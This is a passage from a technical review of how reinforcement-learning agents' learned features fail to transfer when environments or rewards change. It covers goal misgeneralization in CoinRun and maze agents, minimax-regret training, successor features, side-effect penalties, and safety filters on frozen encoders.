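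This suggests that the encoder represented the coin but the policy did not use that representation to choose a direction. However, the coin feature may have depended partly on where coins usually appeared. In one case, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, briefly raised the predicted chance of success from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network misidentified it as a coin. The feature may respond less well to a coin in the middle of a level than to one beside the final wall.

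*Understanding RL Vision* also reports an edit that made the network less sensitive to circular saws. Failures caused by saws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, which confirms that the agent used the saw feature. There was no similar edit for coins, so the evidence that the coin affected the agent's behaviour is weaker.

Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor had learned to move right, and the critic to value a location. A feature can therefore affect the critic's prediction without affecting the actor's choice, even when the two share an encoder.

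A maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese provides clearer evidence. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese in or near the top right corner, and the agents often went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks, which had trained with the cheese in the top right 5 by 5 squares.

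In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their activity with activity from another maze. The mouse's most likely action at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze.

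In mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was nearby. The network could therefore distinguish the cheese from the corner and sometimes acted on that distinction. In other mazes it headed for the corner out of habit, so the failure was mainly in how it decided where to go.

Two other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show that training may not determine what an agent pursues when the environment changes. In one, agents that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted reward equally well in training, but the agents favoured colour, as Hermann and Lampinen's image classifiers did. In the other, agents learned to collect keys and open chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful,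 the agents kept collecting them before opening the remaining chests, although only opening chests earned reward. Since the original task required the agents to find both keys and chests, a missing distinction in their state representations is unlikely to explain this failure.

None of these studies measured recognition and decision regret. For CoinRun, researchers could freeze the encoder and train a new policy head on levels with randomly placed coins. If the new head learned to collect the coins about as well as a fully retrained agent, the original failure would lie in the policy. They should repeat the test with an untrained encoder, because a new head might also succeed with random features.

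### Training on the levels an agent handles worst

Designers often don't know which cue an agent will use as a substitute for the real goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study a way to automatically find levels that reveal the substitution in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the substitute goal perfectly and still do badly at the true one, as in a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along.

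Ordinary training maximises average return, so an agent that always pursues the substitute goal loses little if distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. The agent then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops at any policy within 0.02 of the optimum may produce it. In a new environment made up entirely of distinguishing levels, the loss could be far larger. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

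*Minimax-regret training* instead looks for the policy whose worst case is least bad:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is a level and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that level. An *adversary* chooses levels that maximize the agent's regret, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible return. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary can raise the regret by choosing levels where the coin is away from the end. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return for any new mix of the available levels.

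They tested this idea in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels in the data from 0.001% to 10%. The tasks were to find cheese usually in a corner, find cheese usually on a dish, and collect keys and open chests. Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some with less.

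In practice, the adversary has to estimate the best possible return for each level. The most successful method created new levels by editing existing ones and calculated the best return exactly. It was highly robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested. A more realistic version estimated the best return as the highest achieved so far. It did worse than ordinary training in the key task, where agents rarely achieved a high return in distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimate was too low.

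The guarantee also requires distinguishing levels, either in the data or created by the adversary. Without them, regret-based training cannot teach the difference. The reward must also be correct in unusual levels. The experiments trained the whole network, so they don't show whether the improvement came from new features or from a policy that used existing ones better.

### When ignoring details protects an agent

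Features that leave out irrelevant details can make an agent more robust. Suppose the corridor walls are painted green but the dock doesn't move. A robot whose encoder ignores wall colour will behave exactly as before, but one whose encoder separates red from blue may produce a vector that its head has never received, and the head may then choose a wrong action. Similar problems arise when backgrounds are distracting or when an actor's features record which training level it is in.

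Hiding the colours in Hüyük and colleagues' maze removed the regret completely. In Pong, an agent that saw only the playing field coped with new starting positions and new decorative images. Object-based inputs similarly protected some of Blüml and colleagues' agents. When the boxer turned red, a PPO agent that saw only the outlines of objects kept its score of 96, while the score of an agent that saw ordinary pixels fell from 99 to −1. However, most changes to how a game worked still caused large drops in score for agents with object-based inputs.

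A representation can protect an agent against one change but not another. The Pong agent that received only the frame counter had no information about the decorative images or the ball, so it had almost no regret when the images changed but failed when the ball started from a new position.

Shrinking the representation does not guarantee that the encoder drops the right details. Hüyük and colleagues cut their maze agent's representation from 64 channels, which lowered its decision regret. But the smaller encoders came to rely on door colour instead of door position, so recognition regret rose and total regret did not improve. Recognition regret rose only slightly until the representation was down to 16 channels, so it could shrink somewhat before the encoder lost much that the task needed.

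Compression helps the agent in a new environment if the discarded property doesn't affect the best action there, and harms it otherwise. Training on reward can only test whether a property matters in the situations the agent meets during training. A designer who expects new wall colours can safely hide colour from the encoder, unless colour might later mark the way to the dock.

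## What happens when the objective changes?

A new reward can make an agent's features inadequate even if the environment stays the same. Suppose the robot from the vase corridor keeps its old job, but its owner now subtracts 1 from the reward if the vase is broken when the robot arrives. The vase starts out broken in half the runs.

### A second objective in the corridor

The robot takes four steps from cell 1, so a run with an intact vase earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the vase starts broken, mending it once lowers the return to 0.2, and leaving it broken lowers the return to −0.4. A robot that can see the vase mends it only when necessary and averages (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4.

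A robot whose frozen encoder merges the two cases has to treat them alike. If it always chooses "go", it averages (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.1. If it mends once in every run, it earns 0.2 each time. Mending more often lowers its reward, and choosing at random averages between 0.1 and 0.2. So it can earn at most 0.2, whatever head its designers train on the frozen features. In the terms used for changed environments, the old policy has a decision regret of 0.1 and a recognition regret of 0.2.

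The same limit holds for any network, because no head, however deep, can separate states that the encoder has merged. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove this for safety filters, which check each action before a robot carries it out. They add that a second encoder can recover information the first dropped, but only if the observation contains it.

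### What retraining can repair

If the camera shows the vase, training the encoder on the new reward can restore the distinction between intact and broken vases. From cell 1, always choosing "go" is now worth 0.6 with an intact vase and −0.4 with a broken one, so an encoder that ignores the vase leads to errors in the value head's predictions. In the linear model of training, with the head fixed at $w = (1, 0)$, no weight decay, and the vase coded as +1 for broken and −1 for intact, the vase's weight along $w$ goes from 0 to about −0.497 in 5 time units, close to its final value of −0.5. A real network may learn more slowly, or fail to learn, if it has lost plasticity.

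Retraining can't help if the observation lacks the necessary information. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With only an ordinary colour camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. When an infrared camera was added, it never failed. Kim and colleagues estimated that colour images, which gave some clues such as visible melting, removed only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80% for infrared images.

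Retraining also has drawbacks. The robot has to finish some runs with a broken vase and receive the penalty to learn that broken vases matter. A new encoder changes the input to every other head that uses its features. For example, the statistical guarantee that Mootz and colleagues give for a safety filter requires engineers to freeze the encoder before calibrating the filter, so they would have to recalibrate the filter after retraining.

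Training can even be slower from the old network than from scratch. In *Reward-Predictive Clustering*, Lehnert, Frank and Littman (2022) trained agents to open a combination lock from images of three handwritten digits. Only the first two digits mattered, because the third dial was broken and spun at random. They then changed the winning combination and how the dials worked. A DQN agent that started with its weights from the first lock did worse than one that started with random weights. The agent with the old weights began by repeating its old behaviour, which it then had to unlearn. But it kept its old head as well as its old encoder, so the result doesn't show that the old features were the cause.

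### Moving the goal in a maze

The Atari experiments that moved DQN and PPO between games replaced the heads and continued training. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) ran a stricter test in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, freezing the encoder and training only a new value network on its features.

The agents, variants of DQN, saw a maze of 15 by 15 pixels and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal that the image did not show. The team trained 150 encoders on one goal position, each with one of eight auxiliary losses or none. They then tested each encoder on 173 goal positions, including the original, for a total of 25,950 combinations. They ranked the goals by how easily an agent could reach them from the original goal, so a goal just across a wall from the original could rank as distant.

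Encoders with ordinary ReLU units and no auxiliary loss did worse overall than agents that learned each new task from scratch. Many ReLU encoders worked very well for goals similar to the original and badly for dissimilar ones. This pattern is consistent with features that kept mainly the distinctions the first goal required. Two cells at the same distance from the old goal can have the same action values, even though a new goal lies to the left of one and to the right of the other.

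For ReLU encoders, learning the values of five other goals, in the four corners and the centre of the maze, was the best auxiliary loss and led to successful transfer. Reconstructing the image and predicting the immediate reward were generally not useful. Predicting the agent's own future features was among the best losses for one type of network and among the worst for another. A contrastive method worked well, but with ReLU units, randomly shifting the images worked about as well without the contrastive loss.

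The choice of activation function mattered more than any auxiliary loss. Wang and colleagues also tried the fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), which sorts each of 32 numbers into 20 bins, producing 640 features, most of them zero. Nearly all FTA encoders beat learning from scratch, with or without an auxiliary loss, and did almost as well on dissimilar goals as on similar ones. The number of features alone does not explain this, because ReLU encoders with 640 features still did poorly on dissimilar goals.

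To find out what good encoders had in common, the team measured six properties:

- *complexity reduction*, how simple a function of the features the value is;
- *dynamics awareness*, whether successive states have more similar features than random pairs do;
- *diversity*, whether states with similar values still have different features;
- *orthogonality*, how little the feature vectors of different states overlap;
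- *sparsity*, the share of features that are zero;
- *non-interference*, how little an update for some states spoils the predictions for others.

Diversity comes closest to measuring how far features have specialised in one reward. For $N$ sampled states, it is

$$1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} \min\left(\frac{d^v_{ij}/\max d^v}{d^\phi_{ij}/\max d^\phi + 0.01},\; 1\right)$$

where $d^v_{ij}$ is the difference in value between states $i$ and $j$, and $d^\phi_{ij}$ is the distance between their features. Suppose two states differ in value by 10% of the largest difference. If their features are also only 10% of the largest distance apart, the pair adds 0.91 to the sum, which lowers diversity. If their features are 50% apart, it adds 0.20.

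ReLU encoders with low diversity or low complexity reduction transferred poorly. The best encoders of both types had high complexity reduction, medium to high diversity and dynamics awareness, and medium orthogonality and sparsity. These are correlations, and ReLU encoders with similar measurements sometimes transferred very differently.

With a linear head, no pretrained encoder beat learning from scratch. The frozen features therefore contained useful information about the new tasks that a linear head could not exploit. Wang and colleagues did not probe the features for the agent's position, so it is unclear how many failures came from missing information and how many from information in a form that was hard to use. The maze also contained nothing like the vase, since only the agent's position changed.

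### Features for many rewards

Successor features are designed for agents whose reward will change. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of some features of that step:

$$r(s,a,s') = f(s,a,s') \cdot w$$

The *successor features* $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of those features if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$. The action value is then

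$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

When the reward changes, the agent only has to learn new weights $w$, which is a much simpler problem than learning new values.

In the corridor, four features are enough: steps, arrivals, arrivals with a broken vase, and uses of "go and mend". The original weights are −0.1, 1, 0 and −0.4. The new objective changes the third weight to −1. The table shows the totals for a robot that starts in cell 1 with a broken vase and always chooses "go" after its first action.

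| First action | Steps | Arrivals | Arrivals with a broken vase | Mends | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Go and mend | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the new weights, the robot immediately prefers to mend a broken vase, and it averages 0.4 without learning anything else.

Without the third feature, no choice of weights can express the new objective. Suppose the robot estimates its new weights from runs in which it always chose "go". Half of the arrivals earn 1 and the rest earn 0, so it gives arrivals a weight of 0.5. It then values "go" at 0.1 and mending at −0.3, so it never mends. It earns 0.1 on average, whereas a suitable head on the merged features could earn 0.2.

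An agent can also store successor features for several policies and pick the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that its loss compared with the best policy for the new reward is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(f_{\max}\,\min_j \|w - w_j\| + \varepsilon\right)$$

where $w_j$ are the weights of the tasks it has already solved, $f_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature vector and $\varepsilon$ is the error in its value estimates. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $f_{\max} = 1$, no estimation error and a solved task at a distance of 0.02, the loss is at most 0.4. The bound covers only rewards that the features can express. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also points out this assumption.

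Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a building with four rooms and three classes of object, whose rewards changed 250 times. The method's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies. Agents that learned their features from the first 20 tasks did at least as well as agents with exact features. But the rewards of all three classes varied in those tasks, so every class already affected reward. In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained on four targets also improved on eight others, but its designers had given it the distances to all 12 targets as features.

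### Predicting rewards instead of maximising them

Successor features also depend on the policy and on how the environment works, so an agent may have to relearn them when either changes. *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) proposes reusing only the rule for merging states. A *reward-predictive* representation merges two states only if every sequence of actions leads to the same expected rewards from both.

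In one example, an agent moves around a three-by-three grid and earns a reward for entering the right-hand column. Moving right is always the best action, so an optimal-action abstraction can merge all nine cells, while a reward-predictive one keeps the three columns apart. If the reward moves to another column, the agent needs to know which column it is in, and only the reward-predictive abstraction contains that information.

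To test this more widely, the team listed every possible way of merging nine states. They selected the 5% that earned the most reward in one task and the 5% that best predicted its rewards, then tried both groups on other tasks. The reward-predictive group earned more on average in all three sets of tasks. But the team had built the tasks in two of those sets to share a hidden abstraction. In the third set, grid mazes where every merging did some harm, the advantage shrank when the abstractions were limited to three classes. The team also notes that a representation of columns would be no use in a task arranged in rows.

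The vase corridor shows the same limit. The four classes that predict the original reward can support a new objective that gives different rewards in different cells, while the one-class optimal-action abstraction cannot. But the four classes leave out the vase, so with a penalty of 1 for breaking a vase, the robot again earns at most 0.2.

In the combination lock task, Lehnert, Frank and Littman trained a reward-predictive image encoder on the first lock, then froze it and added a new linear head. The encoder had learned 100 classes, one for each combination of values of the two relevant digits, and ignored the third digit. On two altered locks where the same two digits mattered, the agent with this encoder beat both the retrained DQN and the one that started from random weights.

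On a third lock, the left dial was broken and the ignored third digit became relevant. The frozen encoder's lead was even larger on this lock, although it should have been a handicap. The agent set the middle dial correctly and then kept turning the third dial until the reward arrived, so it never needed to read the third digit. In the corridor, the comparable strategy is to mend in every run, which earns 0.2 instead of 0.4 because each unnecessary repair subtracts 0.4. Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge that in other tasks the agent might have to learn a new policy from scratch.

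Another approach is to decide in advance what future rewards might depend on. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026; research completed in 2021) builds representations from predictions of *outcomes*, features of the environment that could matter to reward in many tasks. If a broken vase is on the list of outcomes, the representation has to track it even before any reward depends on it. But someone has to think to include it. The forward-information objective of Rakelly and colleagues doesn't need a list, but it keeps everything that can be predicted.

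### Penalties for side effects

A designer might try to prevent broken vases with a general penalty for side effects. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the penalised reward as

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

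where $Q_i$ is the action value for the $i$-th of $n$ auxiliary rewards, $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty reflects damage only if the damage changes some $Q_i$. Suppose the auxiliary rewards are computed from the corridor robot's four-class features. Breaking the vase doesn't affect which cells the robot can reach, so a step that breaks it gets the same penalty as one that doesn't. If the broken glass did block the corridor, the penalty would rise even without a vase feature, because the robot could no longer reach some cells. This argument rests on the definitions, and Turner and colleagues did not test it.

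The team tested whether a learned feature could support a useful penalty. In SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, agents earned points for building or removing certain patterns. Green patterns did not affect the reward, and the team scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed them. The single auxiliary reward was the output of an autoencoder that was trained on 100,000 steps of random exploration and compressed the agent's view to one number.

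AUP caused 28% of the side effects of PPO without a penalty in one task, 39% in a second, 63% in a third and about three quarters in the fourth. It also earned 11% more reward in the second task. With a random projection of the image in place of the autoencoder, AUP removed almost half the side effects in the second task but had little effect in most of the others. The feature's content therefore seems to matter, although it didn't have to single out green patterns. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to achieve.

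Agents trained with the penalty usually caused more side effects when the autoencoder's code was larger, apparently because the auxiliary values became harder to learn. The experiment does not answer the frozen-encoder question, because the autoencoder learned without reward and the agent's whole network trained on the penalised reward.

### Corrections from people

Suppose an engineer makes the robot mend the vase whenever it is broken, and this happens to occur in cell 2. A robot that represents only its position can learn that mending is good in cell 2, and it will then mend intact vases there too.

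*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) measured this kind of mistake. People corrected a robot arm's distance from a table, its distance from a person, or the angle of the cup it was holding. The experiments varied which of these features the robot could use to explain the correction. Methods that always assumed their features were adequate learned significant unintended lessons when the relevant feature was missing. The paper proposes estimating how well the available features explain a correction and learning less from it when they explain it badly. This prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it still doesn't learn what the person meant to teach.

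Bobu and Tomlin (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, teach the robot the missing feature. A person guides the arm from positions where the feature is strong to positions where it is weak, and the robot learns the feature from the raw state. In their experiments, this took less data than learning a whole reward function from demonstrations, and the resulting reward generalised better. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports that its method did even better when a feature was missing.

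Engineers programmed the original features in this line of work, so the experiments show the effect of a missing feature but do not test whether reward removes one. The remedy also requires access to the raw state. If a robot's learning system received only the four-class features, it could not learn about the vase this way, however many demonstrations a person gave.

### Adding a safety check later

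Mootz and colleagues come closest to testing a later correction on a frozen encoder. In their experiment, a planner pushed a ball through a simulated maze containing a randomly placed block that was visible to the camera. The planner's world model had learned by predicting its own next features and inferring actions, without reward or safety labels. The team then added a filter to reject pushes that would lead to a collision, and compared three ways of using the safety labels.

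They tested each filter on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same push safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. A filter counted as distinguishing a pair if it allowed the safe push and rejected the dangerous one.

| What the safety labels trained | Pairs told apart | Block collisions allowed | Safe pushes refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
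| A classifier on the frozen encoder | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| The world model and its encoder | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate encoder | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

In the frozen encoder, moving the block changed the features by only about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between different scenes. The filter refused both pushes in 484 pairs and allowed both in the other 116. Like the robot that mends in every run, it could avoid some of the danger only by being too cautious elsewhere.

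The team calibrated all three filters to allow about 2% of dangerous pushes overall, and all three did. But the frozen encoder's filter allowed 15.3% of the pushes in which the block caused the danger. A low average error rate can therefore hide a blind spot if most dangers are of a kind the encoder represents, such as walls.

Adding the labels to the world model's training helped only slightly, so letting a new loss reach the encoder does not guarantee that the encoder will learn the new distinction. The separate encoder had a different design and trained only on safety, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. The comparison also covers only one maze and one world model. Because that model never trained on reward, the result shows what happens once an encoder has lost information, but not how often training on reward causes an encoder to lose it.

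Some newer filters let a user add a constraint while the robot is running. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user supplies an image of a situation to avoid, and the filter steers the robot away from states with similar features. If the encoder merged broken and intact vases, pictures of the two would produce the same features, so no similarity threshold could forbid one and allow the other. Mootz and colleagues' separate encoder avoids this problem because it reads the camera image directly, but it needs labelled examples to learn to recognise a new danger.
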